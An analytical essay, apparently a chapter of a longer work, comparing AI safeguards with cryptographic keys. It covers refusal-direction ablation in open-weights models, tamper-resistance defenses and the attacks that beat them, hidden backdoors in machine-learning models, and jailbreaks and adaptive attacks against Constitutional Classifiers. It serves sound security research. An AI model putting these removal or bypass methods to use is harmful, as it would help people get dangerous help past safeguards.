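The failure of one candidate key does not show that the model contains no key. There is a more general argument that it contains none, which does not depend on the details of any attack.

An attacker who intercepts an AES-encrypted message can't read it without the key. An open-weights model has no equivalent secret. If someone downloads one and it refuses to write code to break the encryption on a bank's web traffic, they already have every weight that produced the refusal and every weight that would have produced an answer without it. They can therefore make the model compute anything it is able to compute.

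The permanent edit is good evidence that refusal training changed what the model does by default with its knowledge of cryptography but did not remove that knowledge. The edit only subtracts something from the weights, and the attacker uses the model's own activations to calculate what to subtract. Neither the edit nor the prompts used to prepare it contain any harmful answers. If the altered model can then write working attack code, that ability must already have been in the file that the developer published as a safe model.

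Refusal training is therefore an example of Shannon's one-key case, because a trusted researcher has no information that a criminal lacks. It also doesn't scramble anything, unlike the flawed DVD system, which scrambled the film, so a buyer without a player key had to do some codebreaking to watch it.

A person can read through a model's 70 billion weights without learning how it refuses, and until 2024 nobody had published this method of switching refusal off. The mechanism was therefore hidden in practice, but only because people generally didn't understand how such models work. Kerckhoffs told the army not to rely on that kind of protection. No developer controlled it, and it disappeared for every model when a few researchers worked out how to switch refusal off.

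Refusal training is still useful in open-weights models, because most people run a model without modifying it. Refusals can stop a curious teenager, or the customers of a company that operates a chatbot built on the model. Those customers cannot change the weights, just like users of any hosted model. The argument against refusal training applies only to the person who operates the model.

### Why no secret does not mean no cost

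This safeguard has no secret because of the operator's position. That doesn't imply that anyone can remove it for $5, which is a measured result and could have been different.

A protection can be completely public and still be hard to defeat. Suppose a developer leaves all the detailed material on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data and announces that it has done so. An attacker who knows this still can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. They would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which might take a good deal of money and skill. The argument about operators doesn't rule out a way of training refusals that would be just as hard to undo.

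The price was only $5 because the models' refusals depended on one direction that was easy to find and had little to do with their other abilities. If refusal had depended on the same activations as grammar and arithmetic, removing it would have left a model that could not write a sentence. The separation between refusal and other abilities resulted from ordinary training methods, not from a decision by the developers, and other methods might produce a different arrangement.

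The designer of a cipher can calculate in advance how much work it would take to try every key, and can double that work by adding one bit to the key. This is hard to achieve without a key, and refusal training offers no equivalent. The only way to learn what removing it costs is to try, and each new method may lower the cost, as happened when the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model fell from under $200 to under $5.

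As with copy protection on films, only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals. If removing them from some future model cost $1 million, and that person put the result online where a million people downloaded it, the cost would average one dollar per download.

### Thousands of altered copies

People have shared the resulting models widely, mostly through Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing open-weights models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counted more than 6,000 models there with refusals removed by ablation, up from about 600 in 2024. A research group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that such models now outnumber those altered by any other method. One reason is that software has automated the procedure, so someone with a cheap laptop can now do what once took a specialist.

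Other counts are hard to compare with this one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models labeled as lacking safeguards in July 2026. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 in November 2025. Sokhansanj had found 8,608 by September 2025, but that search covered every method of removing safeguards and included broader terms such as "roleplay". The totals therefore do not show that altered models have become rarer. They also all depend on labels and exclude models that were altered privately and never published.

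Sokhansanj's survey is the most informative about how people use Hugging Face. The altered models it covered had at least 43.1 million downloads in total. By comparison, a single popular unaltered model had 38.4 million, and altered models made up less than half a percent of everything on the site. Downloads may also overstate the number of users, since someone who runs a model on several rented computers may download it each time. More than 1,300 accounts had published altered models, but nearly 86% of the downloads came from the 20 most popular accounts.

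Models altered to remove refusals usually comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. Counting partial compliance, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion. A person with modest hardware can therefore have a model that rarely refuses, though we can learn little from these rates about the quality of its answers.

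How people use these models is harder to find out, because the models run on private computers. Michigan Public mentions pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used such a model to research explosives for an attack on a building. There are also legitimate users. Security researchers need models that will discuss malware, and police forces may want to simulate a terrorist plot. All of these people can use the same weights, and nothing in a model without a key distinguishes one user from another.

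At least one developer has planned for the removal of its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weights model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and tested how dangerous it was. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since. OpenAI's approach is close to the way Kerckhoffs wanted armies to think about their cipher machines. The company assumed that the model would fall into the wrong hands and assessed the danger without relying on its refusals.

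The consequences of removing safety features from open-weights models grow as the models become more powerful, according to the computer scientist Sirisha Rambhatla, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. She says the leading ones are often not far behind the best closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weights models is helping it catch up with the United States. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face has removed at least one altered model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but thousands of other altered models were still on the site in November.

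## Whether refusal can be made costly to remove without a key

The refusals that cost less than $5 to remove may have been that easy to remove only because nobody had tried to make it harder. A better training method might force an attacker to spend thousands or millions of dollars. Such a safeguard would still have no key, but it could be worth having even after full disclosure.

### More than one direction

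Refusal has turned out to be more complicated than a single direction. Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal direction by subtracting one average from another. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started with a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left ordinary answers unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They ran this search on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

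The search found whole regions of refusal directions. If b₁ and b₂ are two directions at right angles that both control refusal, then every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative,

may control it too. These mixtures fill a wedge, and with three or more starting directions they fill a cone. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions. In the smaller Qwen models the larger cones soon contained many directions that no longer worked, while bigger models could support more dimensions.

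Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer may weaken the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, which suggests that a model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

This more accurate account of refusal led to a better attack. Disabling one mechanism leaves the others running, but an attacker can remove several directions at once. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the attack success rate rose with each independent direction removed, and exceeded the original method's rate once four or more were removed. Edits based on the new search also damaged the model less. On TruthfulQA, where the original edit had lowered scores most, the loss was about 40% smaller on average.

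Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks for something they cannot do, or assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction still leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the length of the other.

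An attacker who works from only one category may therefore achieve little. On Gemma 2 9B, removing any single category's direction undid at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test. But when Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, removing it undid 81.1% of the refusals on Gemma, 69.5% on Llama 3 8B and 87.1% on Qwen 7B. They concluded that the categories share a common core and the differences between them mostly affect how the model words its refusal. An attacker can therefore use the same method with a broader sample of prompts.

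Evidence also suggests that refusal is concentrated in certain weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of 30 requests. Copying the feed-forward weights, which process each fragment of text separately, produced 19, 17 and 27. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block of feed-forward weights in all six searches. The samples were small, and the experiment shows which weights are enough to add refusals to a model, but an attacker may have to change different weights to remove them.

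### Why refusals share a direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the shared direction arises because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. Each training example shifts the model's activations so that the first word of the desired answer becomes more likely. If the answers to a thousand different harmful requests all begin with "I'm sorry", they all push the activations roughly the same way, which creates one strong direction for refusing requests on every subject from poisons to fraud.

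Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the work. For the opening words of the training refusals it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening).

If all 40 refusals in a data set begin the same way, the stable rank is 1. If 30 of them do, it is 1/0.75, or about 1.3, however the other ten begin. Sixteen equally common openings give a stable rank of 16.

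To test the explanation, Labunets trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. The number of different openings used in the refusals varied between runs, from 1 to 4, 8, 12 or 16. Labunets stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the resulting models had similar refusal rates to start with. With more openings, the activations behind the refusals spread over more directions, and removing a single direction undid fewer refusals.

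This supports the objection that refusal is easy to remove because of how developers train it, and that they could train it differently. But the evidence comes from one small model and an attack that removes only one direction. Labunets did not test removing several directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues had already shown to work on other models. Labunets also doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense.

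### Rehearsing the attack

Other researchers have tried to train models specifically for tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard hard to remove by changing the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for large language models, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and simulates attacks on it. In each round, the developer puts a copy of the model through several steps of harmful training, as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the safeguard will survive better in the next copy. Another part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

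The result depended heavily on the training objective. When the model was trained to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to make them rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. The simulated attacker failed throughout when the objective was instead to keep the attacked model as uncertain as possible about what to write.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including many it had not been trained against, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of further training. They assumed that an attacker had the weights but a limited budget, reasoning that anyone willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could build a model without safeguards anyway.

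TAR and its rivals did badly in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with special defenses. The attacker had full access to the weights and could try 40 settings for each attack. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but give no useful answers. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

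At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. TAR did better than the other defenses, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama 3 8B. But even before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on the exam, while the undefended model got about 45%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A model that knows less is also less useful to an attacker, so part of the 0.12 reduction may simply reflect the model's lower ability.

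Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none of the defended models withstood all the attacks while remaining useful. Two of the defenses reduced the Llama models' exam scores to below 10%, and attackers could still get harmful answers from those models. Early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger size does not help.

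The defenses did better against a weak attack. When the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, tuning the settings of the Booster defense lowered the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help a company that trains a model further on its own documents and doesn't want to lose the model's refusals by accident, which can happen even when all the new examples are harmless. Against the same attack at full strength, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defense.

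Inventors usually choose the attacks used to test their own defenses, which is part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers estimate that the best methods withstand several hundred. Outside testers can use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, and full disclosure lets every attacker do the same.

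### An attacker who skips the training

TAR and most competing defenses are designed to resist an attacker who trains the model further. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that need no training against TAR and SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities. One attack removes the refusal direction, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

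Removing the refusal direction got the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to answer 85% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the SEAM version and 26% for the TAR version. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. But against the two defended models, ten variants selected in advance achieved, on average, about 85% of the success rate of all 96.

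TAR's 26% looks like real resistance, but the defense again made the model less capable, with an MMLU score of 47.4% compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. In a separate experiment with the same type of model and the same benchmark, removing the direction succeeded against TAR on 83% of requests. A developer who relied on the first result would have badly overestimated the effort an attack takes.

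Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defense, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), named after the popular term for removing a refusal direction. It applies TAR's idea to this attack. At each step of training, the software calculates the refusal direction, removes it from a copy of the model, and changes the original weights so the copy becomes less likely to write harmful answers. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%.

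On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues compared ART with other defenses and combined it with two of them. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defense | Further training | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone helped against the attack simulated in its training but not against the other. TAR and ART together gave some protection against both, but an attacker could still get answers to two-thirds of requests without training the model. The tests, like ART's simulated attacks, removed only one direction at a time, so protection might be weaker against an attacker who removed several.

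Kuo and colleagues think the defenses fail because they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), avoids that problem, but the capability is then absent rather than hidden.

### What the defender's effort buys

In cryptography, a protection's work factor is the time, computation or money an attacker needs to defeat it. A cipher's designer can raise it with little extra computation by lengthening the key. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles its input in 14 rounds, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key, so the user does about 40% more computation, while the number of possible keys grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

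Rosati, Zeng and colleagues made a comparable calculation for model weights in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They treat tamper resistance as slowing the attacker's training. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the steps must be smaller when a slight change in a weight has a large effect on the model's errors. A defender can therefore try to make the model so sensitive to weight changes that any step large enough to teach it something also wrecks it.

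Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's answers. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2. The defender replaces it with two layers, one that multiplies by 2,000,000 and another that multiplies by 0.000001, so the output stays the same. But if a training step adds 0.0001 to the second number, the pair now multiplies by 202, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original layer would have given 2.0001. Real layers contain tables of numbers, and SpecDef inflates only the strongest parts of a few layers, by a factor the paper calls α, which is a million in this example.

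Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defenses against ordinary further training, and each failed at some learning rate. A model protected by one of them, TAR, was back above 60% on a biosecurity exam after about 66 training steps. When they used SpecDef with its α setting high enough, training broke the model at every learning rate they tried. Applying SpecDef to a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

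They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger. If the attacker adds k − 1 layers for each protected one, the inflation falls from α to its k-th root:

α → α^(1/k).

In a test with one protected layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker needed one added layer when α was 10⁵, since the square root of 10⁵ is about 316. The attacker needed two added layers at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹, so a ten-thousandfold increase in α, from 10⁵ to 10⁹, required two more layers.

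When SpecDef protected all the layers of a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model by a factor of about 4 for an α of 10⁵, 6 for 10⁶ and 10 for 10⁷. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would hardly stop an attacker who can rent a bigger computer.

An attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key in a cipher, but only with the logarithm of α in SpecDef. The defender can raise α with almost no effort, but only to about 10³⁸, because common computer formats cannot hold much larger numbers. Even at that setting, by the rule from the single-layer test, the attacker would need to add only about 15 to 20 layers for one protected layer.

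The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, but other kinds of tamper resistance might do better. It does not cover attacks without training, which SpecDef was not built to stop. Rosati and colleagues recommend methods like SpecDef for preventing accidents, but warn that they would not deter a state trying to develop weapons. SpecDef also blocks harmless training, and many people want open weights so that they can train the model for their own purposes.

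The work factor of any tamper-resistant model also has a limit, because an attacker will not pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train the behaviour back in, build a similar model from scratch, or use somebody else's. If removing the refusals from one model cost $1 million, but an equally capable model without them was free to download, the attacker would take the free one. The protection that tamper resistance gives a model therefore depends on what other developers release. Ciphers have no such limit, because someone who wants to read a particular message gains nothing by building another cipher.

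### Hiding something in a public program

All these defenses can be removed, usually with a modest amount of work. Breaking cryptography can take far more work, even when all the information needed to break it is public. For example, the product of two secret 300-digit primes completely determines them, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Shannon's theory of secrecy left out this difficulty because it assumed an enemy with unlimited computing power. An open-weights model may be a one-key system in Shannon's sense, but it could still be too hard for its operator to take apart.

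Login software already hides passwords this way. It stores a scrambled form of the password, which is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. When a user types a guess, the software scrambles it and compares the result with the stored form. Someone who steals the whole program and reads every line still has to guess the password, and will not succeed if it is long and random.

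Program obfuscation would extend this to other programs. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but does not reveal how it works. A developer could write a program that checks whether a request is harmful, then either refuses it or passes it to a model with no refusal training. After obfuscation, the operator could run the combined program but could not remove the check, because they could not find where it ended and the model began.

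In 2001 Boaz Barak and six other computer scientists proved that the strongest form of obfuscation is impossible in general. In this form, someone who has the obfuscated code can learn only what they could have learned by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Their counterexample, slightly simplified, is a program containing two long random passwords, *a* and *b*, and a secret. If the input is *a*, the program prints *b*. If the input is another program, it runs that program on *a* and prints the secret if the answer is *b*. Someone who can only send inputs would have to guess *a*, but someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself. The copy answers *a* with *b*, so the original prints the secret.

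The proof shows that some programs cannot be obfuscated in this sense, but not that a language model is one of them. Cryptographers have since made progress with a weaker requirement called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator with security based on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and generally trusted.

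These constructions are far too slow for a model with billions of weights. The weaker guarantee also hides only which of two equivalent programs someone started with, so the developer would still have to prove that this makes the unrestricted model inside impossible to extract.

Even if both problems were solved, the operator could still query the program privately without limit, trying thousands of rewordings of a harmful request until one got past the check. They could also train an ordinary model on its answers. A perfectly obfuscated model would be like a hosted model whose provider never read the logs or closed an account. It would also bring back something like a key, because the obfuscator scrambles the program with random numbers that the developer would have to keep secret or destroy.

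Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 that a machine-learning model can contain a backdoor, a hidden way to change its decisions, that only someone with a secret key can use. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that decides on loans. The contractor builds the model to check whether the minor details of an application contain a valid digital signature, and to approve the loan if they do. Only the contractor has the private key needed to make such signatures. The bank could test the model for years without finding an application that triggers the backdoor, because finding one would mean forging a signature.

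Someone who read that model's code might notice the signature check. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Distinguishing a network with this backdoor from one without it would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The contractor's secret is random and cannot be found by querying or inspecting the network, so public weights can contain something very close to a cryptographic key.

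This key gives its holder an extra power over the model, whereas the developer of an open-weights model wants to take a power away from the person who runs it. A developer might try to adapt the idea by locking the dangerous abilities behind a key. But hiding a backdoor does not make it permanent. In 2024 Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that for some kinds of model, an owner can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

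The contractor is safe largely because the bank has no reason to suspect a problem and no way to test whether a fix had worked. The operator of an open-weights model, by contrast, sees every refusal and can immediately test each change to the weights by repeating the request.

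## Classifiers around hosted models and what they keep secret

The user of a hosted model cannot test changes to the weights in this way, and the provider can add a classifier that the user cannot read, edit or switch off. The provider can therefore keep a secret from the people the safeguard has to stop, which the developer of an open-weights model cannot do.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example, guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described them in January 2025 and published a new design a year later. It has explained how they work but kept their weights secret, and many people have tried to get past them.

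### Written rules and synthetic examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English. It lists forbidden subjects, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless subjects that a crude filter might confuse with them, such as school chemistry or the uses of common medicines.

A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers on all these subjects. Software created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and putting them into known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained the classifiers on all these examples and on additional harmless conversations. The examples written from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that has learned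 what to let through can be stricter with everything else. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

The first design had two classifiers, one of which checked the request before the model answered it. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and after every fragment estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off. Users see the answer as the model writes it, so a late cutoff lets them read part of a harmful answer. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, the cutoff came too late in 117.

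### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and challenged them to get the system to answer ten questions about weapons. The top reward of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

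An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The participants knew the system's architecture, and after a first attempt they learned which of their answers had passed. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a programming error that let text through after the classifier had triggered.

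The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, using a smaller model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of computer-generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and raised running costs by 23.7%. The participants in the bounty programme never attacked this version, so its figures come from a weaker test. Its false alarms also fell heavily on legitimate chemistry questions, including 26% of those in a set of very difficult science problems.

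In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to a public challenge with eight questions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

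The system therefore survived the publication of its method fairly well, at least against people typing prompts, but not completely. Many people can use a single universal jailbreak if its inventor shares it, as the programmers who broke the DVD system did. Unlike the film studios, though, Anthropic can change the classifier for everybody at once.

### The 2026 design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with the attacks that had beaten the first design. In many of them, the request or the answer looked harmless by itself, and only reading the two together revealed the problem. The researchers therefore replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the request. The new classifier made successful attacks rarer but cost 50% more to run.

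They brought the cost down by checking in two stages. A cheap first stage looks at everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the activations Claude has already computed while writing its answer. It multiplies them by a list of learned numbers and adds up the results, much as Arditi and colleagues measured how far a model's activations extend along the refusal direction. This costs almost nothing. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

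final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

The table compares the four designs that Anthropic tested. A serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
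| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues also call the last design the most robust because it had the fewest breaks per attempt, but that ranking is based on very few breaks. If the last design had been as easy to break as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two serious breaks on average, so finding one is unsurprising. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns. The safer conclusion is that the last design is about as strong as the previous one at an eighth of the cost.

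Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage designs, and participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last one. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty results depend on the time and tools participants have, and a well-equipped attacker may do better.

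### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume a better-equipped attacker, who may know how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. They cite Kerckhoffs for their assumptions. They attacked 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

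The 12 defenses did not include Constitutional Classifiers, but four were filters designed mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model will read for someone else. An automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. One of the three was Google's Model Armor, whose workings are proprietary, so keeping a filter's weights secret was not enough to protect it. Unlike a user of Claude, however, the attacker could see each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict.

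Nasr and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains from knowing how a defense works. A defense called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute request and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attack that ignored the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Publishing the method would therefore remove most of MELON's protection, which was already weak. Another defense, Data Sentinel, requires the model to repeat a secret word to show that nobody has hijacked it. The attack got past this defense every time without needing the word.

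Human attackers did even better than automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. In the cases where they compared the two approaches, the participants collectively broke every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But people cost more than software, and automated attacks are the greater worry for a company with millions of users.

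Davies and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built such an attack and used it on two hosted systems in November 2025. One was the version of Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the time, shortly before Anthropic began a trial of the 2026 design on the same model. The other was the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had no access to weights, thresholds or confidence scores and could see only whether the system blocked each query.

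| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |

The scores measure how much of the harmful detail on a marking scheme the answers contained, excluding empty answers. Simple follow-up prompting raised the average for Constitutional Classifiers to 68%. An attack that the software developed on a single question also worked on new questions, so it did not have to develop another attack for each one. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

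The low prices don't include the months Davies and colleagues spent developing the method, or the separate jailbreak, found by a person, that they needed to overcome the refusal training of the models behind the classifiers. They also worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. They withheld important details from their paper, and experienced engineers who tried to rebuild the attack from it found that doing so would require substantial further research. Both companies reproduced the attack before publication and have taken measures against it.

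Even so, the attackers knew little more than that a classifier was there. They needed only disclosure of the method, the first of the four degrees, and permission to make hundreds of thousands of queries.

### If the rules or the weights leaked

Anthropic has disclosed part of the second degree, which covers the rules, data and thresholds. Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution for chemical weapons and the instructions that frame the input classifier's task, but left out other details for security. Cunningham and colleagues gave the formula that combines the two scores.

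Publishing the remaining rules would probably not help an attacker much. The example constitution takes its list of restricted chemicals from an international treaty, and an attacker can guess that a company wants to block instructions for making them. The rules would reveal any dangerous subject the company had forgotten, but an attacker could also find the gap by asking about that subject.

The training examples would be more useful to someone building an imitation of the classifier. But the method for making similar examples is already published, and an open-weights model with its refusals removed could write them.

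The threshold is a poor key, even though it is a small secret that the provider can change in a moment, because only a narrow range of values is useful. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day. A threshold that blocks 0.05% of them would stop 5,000, while one as strict as the 2025 prototype's would stop 4.4 million. An attacker can assume that the provider's threshold is close to the first. In testing, Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, and an attacker could set the threshold of an imitation classifier in the same way.

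At the third degree, the attacker has the classifier's weights, so the 660,000 trials in the automated attack on Claude would leave no record on Anthropic's servers. The attacker would also see exact scores instead of verdicts and could calculate which changes to a prompt lower the score fastest.

A study of prompt injection suggests how much inside access can help an attacker. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) examined models that their developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. Earlier tests of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, even for attacks that used the finished model's weights. Yang and colleagues also used copies of the model saved partway through training, and raised the success rate to as much as 96% against the stronger of two defenses. Few thieves would obtain those copies,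 but the earlier tests had missed weaknesses that were present in the finished models.

The 2026 design has an unexpected advantage here, because the probe works on Claude's own activations. Someone who stole only the two classifiers could calculate the second-stage score of any text but not the probe's score. Suppose that the system blocks anything with a final score above 0, and that a disguise lowers the second-stage score to −2 while the probe's score, unknown to the thief, is 2. The final score is

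(0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −2) = 0.2,

and the system blocks an answer that looked safe on the thief's computer. The thief could look for disguises that score even lower at the second stage, since −3 would be enough in this example, but would be working partly blind. To calculate the probe's score as well, they would need the weights of Claude itself. At that point they would have reached the fourth degree and could run Claude without any classifiers.

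### Are the hidden weights a key?

A defender of hosted classifiers could argue that their weights serve as a key. Like the 128 random bits of an AES key, the weights are secret while the method is public, and an attacker who had them would be much better off.

The weights do badly, however, on the five conditions for a key. They are large, and they have to be on every machine that checks traffic, whereas a key can stay in a single protected chip. This gives thieves more chances to steal them and careless employees more chances to leak them. They are also slow to replace. A new classifier needs training, a threshold that customers will tolerate, and more red-teaming, because it may have a weakness that the old one lacked.

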